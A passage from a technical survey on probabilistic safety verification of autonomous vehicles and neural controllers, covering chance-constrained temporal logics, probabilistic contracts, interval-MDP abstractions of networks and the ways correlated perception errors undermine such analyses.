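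This procedure could show which perception errors the vehicle tolerates if an analyst treats the controller and vehicle as the component and the perception error as the input. The analyst would then measure how often the network's errors satisfy the formula. Step 3 is a falsification search, so it does not prove the formula correct.

### What a formula keeps and discards

For example, an analyst could apply such a formula to a vehicle that must stay within 2.5 metres of a line. Suppose the vehicle drifts sideways at no more than 0.5 metres per second while the error is above 1 metre, and the controller otherwise brings it back to within 1 metre of the line before the next episode. The vehicle can then tolerate an episode of up to 3 seconds. According to the table, it stays within 2.5 metres of the line during an episode with a probability of about 0.99, or at least 0.96 if the analyst uses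 the lower limit.

This calculation needs neither a transition matrix nor an assumption about how errors within an episode are related, but the formula leaves out much of what a confusion matrix records. It gives one probability for all positions, although the network may recover more slowly near the edge of the taxiway. It does not limit the size of the error before the deadline, so the analysis had to limit the vehicle's drift in another way. It also allows the error to rise above 1 metre again immediately after falling below it. An engineer could add requirements such as G(e < 3), but the data would have to support each one separately.

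The formula also does not describe episodes in which the error fails to recover in time, so a conservative analysis has to count them all as failures, as with estimates that fall outside the discs of Hsieh and colleagues.

### Chance constraints on a Gaussian estimate

Other logics use the uncertainty that the perception system estimates as the vehicle operates. *Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) introduces probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), whose basic formulas are chance constraints, meaning inequalities that must hold with at least a given probability. The temporal operators work as in STL. The distributions change as new sensor data arrive, so a path may satisfy a formula at one moment and violate it at the next.

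To plan a path, a controller must turn each chance constraint into an ordinary inequality. Suppose a vehicle at position x approaches a wall. The perception system estimates the wall's position W as normally distributed with mean μ = 10 metres and standard deviation σ = 0.4 metres. The vehicle must stay in front of the wall with probability at least 0.95:

P(x < W) ≥ 0.95.

The probability that the wall is at or before x is Φ((x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This must be at most 0.05, so (x − μ)/σ must be at most Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.645. The constraint is therefore

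x ≤ μ − 1.645σ = 9.34 metres.

A fixed safety margin of 0.66 metres now accounts for the uncertainty, so no random quantity remains. For a probability of 0.999, the margin would be 3.09σ, or 1.24 metres.

The general case has several state variables. If x is the state vector and the coefficients α of a linear inequality are normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, then αᵀx is also normally distributed, with mean μᵀx and variance xᵀΣx. The constraint P(αᵀx < 0) > 1 − ε then becomes

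μᵀx − Φ⁻¹(ε)·√(xᵀΣx) < 0.

(Some intermediate lines of the published derivation omit the square root, but the final formula is correct.) For ε below 0.5, the states that satisfy this inequality form a convex set, which makes optimisation efficient. Sadigh and Kapoor prove that the planning problem stays convex if the formula uses only "and" and G. "Or", F and U require extra 0–1 variables, which make the problem harder.

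In one of their tests, a simulated quadrotor flies from one point on the ground to another beneath a ceiling whose location it does not know. It senses points around itself, and a classifier learns from them which regions are free. From 0.1 seconds onwards, the quadrotor must be in a free region with probability above 0.95 at every moment. Each planning step took less than 2 seconds in all their examples. The classifier is linear and Bayesian, so it provides a normal distribution directly. With an ordinary deep network, an engineer would have to add a method for estimating the network's uncertainty.

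The guarantee depends on that estimate. If the perception system reports a standard deviation half as large as the true one, the margin of 1.645σ is only 0.82 true standard deviations, and the probability of hitting the wall rises from 5% to about 21%. The guarantee also applies to each moment separately, so the probability of a violation during the whole flight can be much higher than 5%.

### Several constraints at once

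Jha, Raman and colleagues (2018) developed a closely related logic, C2TL, in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*. They also attach probabilities only to statements about a single moment. They argue that perception gathers information about one instant, while timing requirements come from the vehicle's mission and involve no uncertainty.

A C2TL chance constraint can cover a combination of inequalities, for example that the vehicle avoids every obstacle with probability at least 1 − δ. Jha and colleagues use the union bound to divide the permitted risk δ among the individual inequalities. With four inequalities and δ = 0.01, each gets 0.0025, which increases the margin from 2.33σ to 2.81σ. (They claim that the bound is exact for independent events. It is exact for events that cannot occur together, and only nearly exact for independent events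 with small probabilities.)

Dividing the risk equally wastes some of it on distant obstacles. Jha and colleagues therefore reduce the share of every inequality that has slack and give the difference to those that limit the path. This can produce a path with a lower objective value without increasing the total risk.

In one test, they planned a path through a map in which the positions of the walls and a central obstacle were uncertain. This took 4.1 seconds, compared with 25.2 seconds for an earlier method. With the violation probability limited to 0.01, the path hit something in 8 of 10,000 simulations, less than a tenth of the limit. With a limit of 0.001, there were no collisions. The simulations drew the wall positions from the same normal distributions the planner used, so they show that the translation is conservative but do not test the perception model.

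Negation works differently in these logics. Sadigh and Kapoor negate a constraint by reversing the inequality inside the probability. If an obstacle is to the left with probability 0.6, then neither "left with probability at least 0.95" nor its negation, "not left with probability at least 0.95", holds. If the threshold were 0.2 instead of 0.95, both would hold. C2TL has both this negation and the ordinary logical one. Jha and colleagues show that the reversed-inequality negation implies the logical one when the permitted risk is below 0.5, which lets them use half as many auxiliary variables.

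Under either logic, the robot has no reason to look more closely at something it is unsure about. *Active Perception and Control from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodrigues da Silva, Kurtz and Lin, 2019) presents a method that plans over beliefs, which are probability distributions over the true state, and adds actions that improve the robot's confidence when the requirement calls for it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes planning over beliefs as a common approach to noisy perception, with applications to exploration rovers and aerial robots.

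### Combining the guarantees of two components

An assume-guarantee contract consists of the assumptions A that a component makes about its environment and the guarantees G that it gives in return. A component M satisfies the contract if M ∩ A ⊆ G, that is, if everything it does under the assumptions is within the guarantees. For two components, Nuzzo (2021), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, gives the combined contract as

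G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G₁ ∪ ¬G₂.

The combined assumption can be weaker than A₁ ∩ A₂ because one component's guarantee may already provide part of what the other assumes.

*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (Li, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2017) writes such contracts in Stochastic Signal Temporal Logic (StSTL), which also attaches probabilities to individual inequalities. One of Nuzzo's examples requires that if a battery's charge is at or below 0.25, it reaches 0.4 within 5 units of time, with probability 0.95. A requirement on how a perception error recovers would have the same form. An extended version, *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design* (2019), provides algorithms that check, for linear stochastic systems, whether contracts are consistent and whether one refines another, meaning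 it assumes no more and guarantees no less. As in C2TL, conservative approximations make the probabilistic constraints manageable.

Two probabilistic guarantees can be combined without assuming independence if the second is conditional on the first being met. Suppose the network recovers from an error within 3 seconds with probability at least 0.99, and when it does, the vehicle then stays in its lane with probability at least 0.98. The probability that both happen is at least 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97.

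A common mistake is to compute the probability of the whole statement "if the error exceeds 1 metre, it recovers within 3 seconds". This statement is true in every run without a large error, so a network whose error exceeds 1 metre in 4% of runs and never recovers still satisfies it with probability 0.96. The analyst needs the probability of recovery among the runs in which a large error occurs.

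One component can change the conditions under which another was tested. Suppose a network recovers with probability 0.99 in most positions and 0.59 in some difficult ones, which made up a tenth of the test data. Its average is 0.95. If a new controller brings the vehicle into difficult positions half the time, the average falls to 0.79. Both components still behave as they did in testing, but the guarantee for the network is no longer valid. A contract can prevent this only if its assumptions limit how often difficult positions occur or if it gives a separate recovery probability for them.

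Requirements on a complete system are usually much stricter than 0.95 per episode. Hampus and Nyberg give the example of a probability below 0.05 of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours. If every unrecovered error were unsafe, a network that recovers with probability 0.99 could have only about five episodes in that time before reaching this limit. In *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, they list machine learning and "ghost objects" reported by sensors among the reasons contracts need probabilities.

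Nuzzo also describes contracts for neural networks, but these are robustness contracts, which require the output to stay within a given distance of its reference value whenever the input stays within a given distance of a reference input. A solver either proves this or finds an image that violates it. As with other worst-case methods, the result does not show how often failures occur. A project at the University of California, Berkeley, aims to add stochastic contracts and data-driven models for such systems, and CPS-VO's *CAREER* page lists it as running from October 2024 to October 2026. Conformal prediction, covered later, can also provide a probabilistic guarantee by bounding a system's STL robustness directly from recorded runs.

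## Abstractions of neural controllers and learned dynamics

Perception abstractions depend on test images because nobody can list every image a camera might produce. A neural controller that reads the state directly has only a few inputs, each a physical quantity with a known range. An analyst who has the network's weights can therefore compute bounds on its output that hold for every state in a region and need no confidence level.

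The same calculation works for learned dynamics, where a network trained on recorded motion predicts the next state. Gusts of wind or a pilot's slow reactions, for example, then make the motion random, and the analyst still has to describe this randomness with probabilities.

### From a network to transition intervals

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, consider systems of the form

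x(t+1) = f_a(x(t)) + v(t).

The network f_a predicts the next state under action a, and the noise v has a normal distribution with known covariance. A single f_a can combine a learned model of a vehicle with a neural controller, and the action then switches between controllers. The method turns such a system into an interval MDP:

1. Rescale the state so that the noise is independent in each direction with variance 1, and divide the safe region into rectangular cells. One absorbing state represents everything outside.
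2. For each cell and action, find two linear functions that enclose the network's output throughout the cell. Their values at the corners give a box that contains every predicted next state.
3. For each target cell, compute the lowest and highest probability that the noise carries the system there from a point in the box.
4. Find the strategy with the highest guaranteed probability of satisfying a temporal-logic requirement.
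5. Split the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty, and repeat.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows steps 2 and 3. Suppose a network predicts a vehicle's next distance from a line as

f(x) = x − 1.5·max(0, x − 1),

so the vehicle ignores offsets of up to 1 metre and corrects larger ones. Take the cell from 0.8 to 1.2 metres. The term max(0, x − 1) is a ReLU function with its kink inside the cell. It lies above the line x − 1 and below the line 0.5x − 0.4, which joins its values at the two ends. Substituting these lines gives

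0.25x + 0.6 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1.5 − 0.5x.

The lower function equals 0.8 at one end of the cell and 0.9 at the other, while the upper function equals 1.1 and 0.9 at the same ends. The prediction therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.1 metres. The true maximum is 1.0 metres, so the upper bound is somewhat loose.

Let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. From a predicted position m, the probability of landing between a and b is

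Φ((b − m)/0.2) − Φ((a − m)/0.2).

This probability is highest when m is closest to the middle of the target and lowest when m is farthest from it. For the target from 1.2 to 1.6 metres, m = 1.1 gives 0.302 and m = 0.8 gives 0.023. The table shows the intervals for this and two other targets, before and after splitting the starting cell at 1 metre.

| Next position | From 0.8–1.2 m | From 0.8–1.0 m | From 1.0–1.2 m |
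|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.8 m | 0.067–0.477 | 0.157–0.477 | 0.157–0.302 |
| 0.8–1.2 m | 0.477–0.683 | 0.477–0.683 | 0.625–0.683 |
| 1.2–1.6 m | 0.023–0.302 | 0.023–0.157 | 0.067–0.157 |

Splitting at the kink makes the network exactly linear on each half, which cuts the highest probability of drifting outwards from 0.302 to 0.157. With several state variables, the probability is a product of one such factor per variable. A model with 10,000 cells has 100 million pairs of cells per action, so Adams and colleagues group the targets that share extreme points and evaluate the formula at those points instead of solving an optimisation problem for each pair.

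### Where to refine

Adams and colleagues score each cell to choose which ones to split. The score is the gap between the cell's upper and lower probabilities of satisfying the requirement, multiplied by the total width of the intervals for transitions into the cell. (The published formula subtracts the upper probability from the lower, which would make the scores negative.) The program splits the highest-scoring cells, each in the direction in which the linear bounds stretch it most.

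Smooth noise helps this procedure. As the cells shrink, the prediction and the probability of reaching any given target both vary less within each cell, so the total width of the intervals from a cell also shrinks. This avoids the counterexample of Gracia and Lahijanian.

Adams and colleagues ran three kinds of experiment on a laptop.

| System | Network | Final number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
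| Car passing an obstacle, 3 state variables | 4 layers of 50 neurons | about 10,000 | 36 min |
| Nonlinear system, 2 state variables | 3 layers of 20 neurons | 1,500 | 65 s |
| Nonlinear system, 5 state variables | 5 layers of 100 neurons | about 15,000 | 2 h |

The article shows the probability bounds as coloured maps. For the car, green marks starting cells with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.95, red marks those that cannot reach 0.95, and orange marks the undecided ones. Refinement concentrated on the corners of the obstacle and used about a fifth of the cells of a uniformly fine grid. With five state variables, the method still showed that much of the region almost always or almost never satisfies the requirement. A uniform grid of 15,000 cells would have fewer than seven divisions along each axis.

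These bounds hold for the trained network plus Gaussian noise. They apply to a real car only to the extent that its deviations from the network's predictions follow the assumed distribution.

### Unknown noise

Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, drop the assumption about the distribution but require known equations of motion. They take N independent samples of the disturbance and give each a probability of 1/N. From the regions reachable under these samples, they compute lower and upper transition bounds in the way described earlier, and then widen them by a margin ε on each side. Hoeffding's inequality gives

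ε = √(ln(2/β) / 2N)

for a confidence level of 1 − β.

With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, ε is 0.043 for a single transition. If the 5% chance of error had to cover all 225 million pairs of cells in a 15,000-cell model, the union bound would raise ε to 0.107. Each of thousands of unlikely targets could then receive a probability of at least 0.1, and the ten worst could together receive nearly all the probability. Gracia and colleagues address this by adding bounds on clusters of cells and on the region that the observed disturbances can reach. They report needing up to a thousand times fewer samples than earlier methods.

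Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*, look for a sequence of trained controllers that completes a task with probability one under bounded disturbances, so they don't work with probabilities between zero and one. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a vehicle subject to it usually has some chance of failing, and the search would find nothing. The method may also miss a sequence that would succeed.

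### Probabilities for a neural controller

A controller that picks from a short list of commands allows a simpler abstraction. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) uses a network verifier to find the set A_c of commands that the network could give somewhere in cell c. The model assumes that the network could give any of these commands at every point in the cell.

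The dynamics have a finite number of random outcomes. Outcome i has probability p_i and, under command a, takes the cell into a region that overlaps a set of cells C_i(a). The bound on the probability of an eventual failure is

P(c) = max over a in A_c of Σ_i p_i · max over c′ in C_i(a) of P(c′).

The model thus has the structure of the set-valued MDPs described earlier, with one group of cells for each outcome.

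The two maxima are also the sources of looseness. Suppose a command has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cells each outcome may reach have failure probabilities of 0.01 to 0.02 for the first, 0.02 to 0.05 for the second and 0.05 to 0.30 for the third. Taking the worst cell for each outcome gives an overall failure probability of 0.085, and taking the best gives 0.021. Most of this gap comes from the third outcome, and the gap carries over into every earlier step.

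Katz and colleagues first split cells that contain more than one possible command, which produces small cells along the network's decision boundaries. During the probability calculation, they also split a cell if one outcome may lead to failure probabilities that differ by more than a threshold. They apply a second threshold to the difference between commands.

They tested the method on networks that tell a pilot to climb, descend or do neither, loosely based on the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Each previous instruction has its own network, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Each network takes as inputs the other aircraft's relative altitude, the two vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are also less than 100 feet apart vertically. The model is deliberately pessimistic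 about the pilot, who responds one second late and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time after an instruction.

In a smaller version of the problem, the other aircraft descends at 90 feet per second. Each bound below is the highest over all starting cells 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

| Splitting during the calculation | Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
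| none | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| outcomes differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| outcomes differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| outcomes differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| outcomes or commands differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Nearly all the improvement in the bound came from locating the next state more accurately. Knowing the network's commands precisely was not enough to make the bound useful. The last row took four times as long as the one above it and lowered the bound by only 0.004. By comparison, a uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million cells.

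Analyzing the complete problem took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a bound of 0.0605, for a cell in which both aircraft descend rapidly, one about 660 feet below the other. For level flight the bound was 0.0473. Both figures are for the worst starting cells under a pessimistic model, so they do not predict how often aircraft would collide in service. Collision rates in 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points followed the same pattern but were slightly lower. The analysis also exposed an error in how an early version of the networks was generated.

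The controller in this study receives the true state. Katz and colleagues say that their method will not scale to images.

### A small substitute for an image controller

Some networks turn an image directly into a steering command, with no estimate of the state in between. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, replace such a controller with small networks that read the state:

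1. Run the image controller from many starting states, and record the true states and the commands.
2. Train a small network to give the same commands from the states alone. The training also keeps its Lipschitz constant low, because computed bounds are tighter for a network whose output changes slowly.
3. Compute the set of states that the vehicle can reach at each step under the small network.
4. Measure how much the two controllers differ, and widen the computed sets accordingly.
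5. Where the difference is too large, divide the region and train a separate network for each part.

Step 4 uses conformal prediction, covered later. In each region, Geng and colleagues draw 60 random starting states and run both controllers from each. They record the largest distance between the two paths for each starting state and take the 58th smallest of the 60 distances. For a new starting state drawn in the same way, the paths stay within this distance with probability at least 0.95. A variant compares the controllers' commands instead of their paths and widens the range of commands at every step.

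The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method verified on three standard control problems. The first column is for a baseline that applies conformal prediction directly to the image controller.

| System | No small networks | Widened paths | Widened commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.656 | 0.794 | 0.405 |
| Car climbing a hill | 0.469 | 0.721 | 0.266 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 0.670 | 0.745 | 0.724 |

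Widening the commands usually verifies less because the analysis must allow for the largest difference at every step, always in the most harmful direction, while in reality many of these differences cancel out. Each analysis took about six hours. At least 97.9% of the cells that these methods declared safe were safe in simulation, above the required 95%.

The sampling does not fully support the published theorem, which states that, with probability 0.95, the widened sets contain every path of the image controller from the region. The 58th smallest distance gives a bound for one random starting state, not for every state in the region. Suppose the image controller fails badly from 2% of the starting states. With probability 0.88, at most two of the 60 samples are such states, and the calculation ignores the two largest distances. The region can then be judged safe even though the controller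 fails from some of its states.

Geng and colleagues also assume that each state produces exactly one image, which excludes changes in lighting. To test this assumption, they added random errors to the state before rendering the image. At the larger of two reported error levels, the method that widens the paths verified a 0.527 share of the safe pendulum cells, down from 0.794. Nearly all the verified cells were still safe.

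### Replacing the camera instead

Later work mostly keeps the image controller and replaces the camera. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network to generate the image for a given state. The training gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller and penalises generated images that lead the controller to issue a different command than it would for the real image.

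They also split cells according to why the analysis failed. A "mixed" cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so it has to be cut along the boundary between them, which a Gaussian process locates from simulations. In a "loose" cell, all starting states have the same outcome, but the computed sets are too wide to show it. The program cuts such a cell along the state variable that most affects the controller's commands. For the cart and pole, this method left 8.18% of the starting region undecided, compared with 21.88% for halving every side within the same time budget.

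The resulting proof covers only the loop with the generated images. The 2023 method statistically compared its substitute with the image controller running on the original images, but the newer method makes no such comparison. Akinwande and colleagues also object that a network that generates one image per state leaves out the variation that makes vision hard to verify. In their own generator, conditions such as lighting stay constant during each training run, but their proof lets them change freely at every step, so it also covers flickering light that a camera would not see.

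*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes how the image changes when, for example, a robot arm turns from 40 to 45 degrees, instead of using a trained image generator. It combines bounds on the change in the image with bounds on the controller and the dynamics.

### How the methods fail

The number of cells limits every method that divides the state space. Halving the width of all cells multiplies their number by 8 with three state variables and by 32 with five, and the number of cell pairs by 64 and 1,024. Adaptive splitting delays this growth but does not remove it, as the ten-day calculation shows.

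Loose bounds are easy to notice, since an analyst who gets a collision probability of "at most 1.0" knows that more splitting is needed. But a bound computed from too few samples can be narrow and wrong, and nothing in the result shows the error.

The number of samples per region also has to grow with the number of regions. Geng and colleagues used 64 regions for the pendulum and allowed a 5% error in each. Limiting the total error over all regions to 5% with the union bound would require at least 1,279 pairs of runs per region instead of 60, or about 82,000 in all.

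## Where abstractions lose the network's failures

Most perception errors do no harm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) calculates how much lost speed, braking or steering each detection error would cause in two public driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. An abstraction can therefore match the network's average error rate, which mainly reflects harmless errors, and still give a badly wrong probability for the few patterns of errors that cause a crash.

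### Errors that last

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, and the car crashes after five misses in a row. If misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses the obstacle in all five given frames is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001.

Now let the misses depend on the light. In one run in ten, a low sun makes the detector miss 90% of frames. In the other runs it misses 1.1%, which keeps the average at 10%. The probability of five misses is then

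0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.011⁵ ≈ 0.059,

or almost 6,000 times higher. A confusion matrix counted from shuffled images would be the same in both cases. The gap narrows over longer periods but stays large. Over 50 frames, the crash probability is about 0.0004 with independent misses and about 0.1 with the light-dependent ones, because nearly every run in low sun contains five misses in a row.

The assumption of independence matters even more when a car tolerates more misses. In the case study in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker, a program that remembers detected objects, loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. With the numbers above, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if the misses are independent and 0.023 if the light lasts for the whole run.

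Recent measurements confirm that errors persist across frames. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tests a system that recognises road works from video. The system switched to its advisory state too early or too late by a median of 39 frames (1.3 seconds) and a mean of 2.7 seconds. A system that switches 39 frames late is wrong for 39 frames in a row. Some of the offset may come from the human labels, because the start of a work zone is ambiguous. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports late detection in road tests where a person partly hid a stop sign. The predictions at first agreed that there was no sign.

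Lasting errors can be less dangerous than independent ones, depending on which pattern of misses the controller can tolerate. If a single miss were enough for a crash, the probability of a crash over five frames would be 0.41 under independence but only 0.15 in the low-sun example, because the misses there are concentrated in a few runs.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested how missed detections affect collisions, using the open-source driving software Apollo in a simulator. The car followed another vehicle to a red light while they varied the share of frames with a detection and the average length of the gaps between detections, up to 10 seconds. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then stayed level. Gap length had a much larger effect, and with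 short gaps the car could avoid a collision even at low detection rates.

The result was the opposite with a jaywalking pedestrian, where frequent short errors were worse than rare ones. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated them as a new object. When this happened in nearly half the frames, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict the crossing or brake.

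### Models with memory

The simplest remedy is to let the chance of a miss depend on the previous frame, as in the two-state Markov chain that Piazzoni and colleagues used for the gaps. In the low-sun example, two successive misses have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011² ≈ 0.081, so in a chain fitted to this example, a miss follows a miss with probability 0.081 / 0.1 = 0.81.

| Model (all with 10% misses) | Five misses in a row | Fourteen in a row |
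|---|---|---|
| independent frames | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| one frame of memory | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| light fixed for the whole run | 0.059 | 0.023 |

One frame of memory removes most of the error for five misses. For fourteen misses, the result is still less than a third of the true value because the last frame alone is a poor indicator of the light.

Adding memory to the abstraction requires more data. TaxiNet has 15 combinations of position and heading, so if the next estimate depends on both the true state and the previous estimate, the matrix needs 225 rows instead of 15. The 11,108 test images would average about 49 per row, and they would help only if they came from continuous recordings. The model checker also has to include the previous estimate in its state.

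A model that matches the overall distribution of errors may still misrepresent how each error depends on earlier ones. *Statistical Sensor Modelling for Autonomous Driving Using Autoregressive Input-Output HMMs* (Listo Zec, Mohammadiha and Schliep, 2018) demonstrated this on production sensors from Volvo Cars. The study compared distances to other road users measured by a combined radar and camera system with those measured by a more precise LiDAR. This gave about 12,000 error sequences for fitting and 2,000 for testing.

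Their starting point was a hidden Markov model, which switches between unobserved states (four in this study), each with its own distribution of errors. Once the hidden state is known, successive errors are independent. The extended model adds the previous error Y(t−1) and a list X(t) of circumstances, such as the car's speed and the length of the tracked object. In hidden state i, the mean error is

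μ_i · (1 + a_i·X(t) + b_i·Y(t−1)).

In the full version, the probabilities of switching between hidden states also depend on X(t). The first two columns below use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The last column compares generated sequences with real ones, on a scale not given in the study.

| Model | Distance for the errors | Distance for frame-to-frame changes | Average deviation from real sequences |
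|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary hidden Markov model | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| extended, fixed switching | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| extended, variable switching | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The ordinary model matches the overall distribution of errors almost as well as the best model but is much worse at reproducing how the errors change over time. A histogram cannot reveal this fault because it ignores the order of the errors. Listo Zec and colleagues left tests in a simulated vehicle to future work, so the table does not show how much the difference matters for safety.

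Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, replayed 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each through Apollo's perception software. They divided the car's surroundings into sectors of 30 degrees and rings of 10 metres, with four levels of visibility. Each combination has a two-state chain for detection and a normal distribution for position errors, with seven parameters in total. Out to 100 metres, this makes 480 combinations and 3,360 parameters. Where data are scarce, smoothing pulls the parameters towards those of neighbouring zones. The dataset has object labels only every half second, so the chains cannot represent shorter gaps in detection.

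They fitted one such model to a camera alone, one to LiDAR alone and one to all sensors together, and ran each 500 times per scenario. With the camera model, the car came within 1 metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs and of a slower vehicle ahead in 61.6%. With the other two models neither happened, which for 500 runs means a rate below about 0.7%. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did. Its large position errors caused the failures, so a comparison of detection rates would not have revealed the problem.

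A proof can also account for misses that depend on earlier ones. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model misses with a continuous-time Markov chain and add Gaussian measurement noise. For linear dynamics, they derive a condition under which the mean squared deviation from the desired state stays bounded.

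In a one-variable example with invented numbers, a car's deviation from its desired following distance shrinks at a rate of 1 per second while its detector sees the vehicle ahead and grows at 0.5 per second while the detector misses it. The detector misses the vehicle 10% of the time. The condition then holds only if misses last less than 0.94 seconds on average. Longer misses occur less often if the total stays at 10%, but the deviation grows exponentially during each one, so the longest misses dominate the mean square.

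The result is restricted to linear dynamics, which Yan and colleagues defend by suggesting that other parts of the control system can compensate for the nonlinear remainder. It also bounds an average at each moment, not the probability of a collision during a run.

### Causes missing from the state

In the low-sun example, the analyst could drop the memory by adding the light to the state, because the misses are independent given the light. A surrogate without memory can thus produce lasting errors if their cause is among its inputs. The LiDAR surrogate of Sadeghi and colleagues treats every frame separately, but one of its inputs is how much of an object is hidden, so an object that stays hidden keeps a high probability of being missed.

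It is hard to know which causes of failure to include. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) built a surrogate for an obstacle detector from 37,498 labelled vehicles in street photographs. The surrogate's 14 inputs describe each vehicle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. They acknowledge that time of day, weather and reflections from the road probably matter too.

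The surrogate's 14 inputs seem to leave much of the variation in detection unexplained. Its cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong predictions, was 0.226, only 13% lower than the 0.260 of a model that gives every vehicle the same detection probability. Some of the remaining error may be pure chance, but some probably comes from causes that persist across frames, such as a car's colour or the light. In a simulation, the surrogate draws a new random result for every frame, as if all of the remaining error were chance.

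Simple models also ignore how other vehicles block the sensor's view and cause missed detections. Traffic simulators often drop vehicles at random, with a probability that rises with distance. Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, trace the chain of vehicles between the sensor and each target and train a network to predict whether a LiDAR detector will find the target. Given one detected and one missed vehicle, the network scores the detected one higher 94% of the time in simulated data and 86% in real data. In tests on traffic-light control and on reconstructing vehicle paths, its results were closer to the real detector's than those of the simpler models.

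Their model leaves out false detections because these are rarer than misses. But in the real data, the detector produced 2.65 false detections and 3.30 misses per frame, so the model omits nearly half of the errors.

Each added variable requires labels in the test data and a description of how it changes over time. If nobody knows how often a low sun occurs, the analyst can model the light as a nondeterministic choice in a Markov decision process. This is conservative, but the bound for five misses becomes 0.9⁵ = 0.59, ten times the true value in the example. With less work, the analyst can check whether a miss makes another miss in the next frame more likely than expected from the state alone. If it does, the state omits something, although the check does not show what.

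Omitting causes of failure also undermines calculations that combine several sensors. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) calculates that an obstacle detector for freight trains could keep its rate of hazardous failures below 10⁻⁷ per hour with cameras alone, at speeds up to 120 kilometres per hour. The detector has three modules with two channels each, and the train falls back to a safe state if the modules disagree. The calculation requires the channels to fail independently. If two cameras each miss 1% of obstacles, they both miss a given obstacle with probability 0.0001 if they fail independently, but 0.01 if fog causes every miss. Sensors of different types, such as radar and infrared, are less likely to fail for the same reason, and Peleska and colleagues suggest adding them to reduce the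 risk further.

### Narrow regions of failure

A network may fail only in a small part of the state space. If this part covers 0.1% of the states, the probability that 1,000 test images from uniformly chosen states all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A smooth surrogate fitted to these images then predicts good performance throughout, because it interpolates between data points. Even if one image lands in the region, a surrogate that smooths out noise will largely smooth out the failure too. The smoothing between zones in Piazzoni and colleagues' model carries the same risk, because a zone without data takes the average of its neighbours.

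A small share of states can affect a large share of runs. For example, if the markings have worn away on a 3-metre stretch of a 3-kilometre runway, that stretch is only 0.1% of the length, but every aircraft that rolls the full length crosses it.

Reducing the chance of missing the region to 5% takes about 3,000 images sampled uniformly. If an analyst correctly suspects that the whole region lies within a particular 1% of the states, taking half of the 1,000 images from there makes the chance of missing it practically zero. If the suspicion is wrong, only 500 images cover the other states, and the chance of missing the region rises from 37% to 60%. The analyst must also weight the results, because the extra images would otherwise exaggerate how common failures are.

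Peleska and colleagues choose the regions by analysing the network's layers to divide the possible images into classes. They then use statistical tests across these classes to estimate the remaining error probability with an upper confidence limit. The method needs access to the network's weights.

### Sampling where failures are likely

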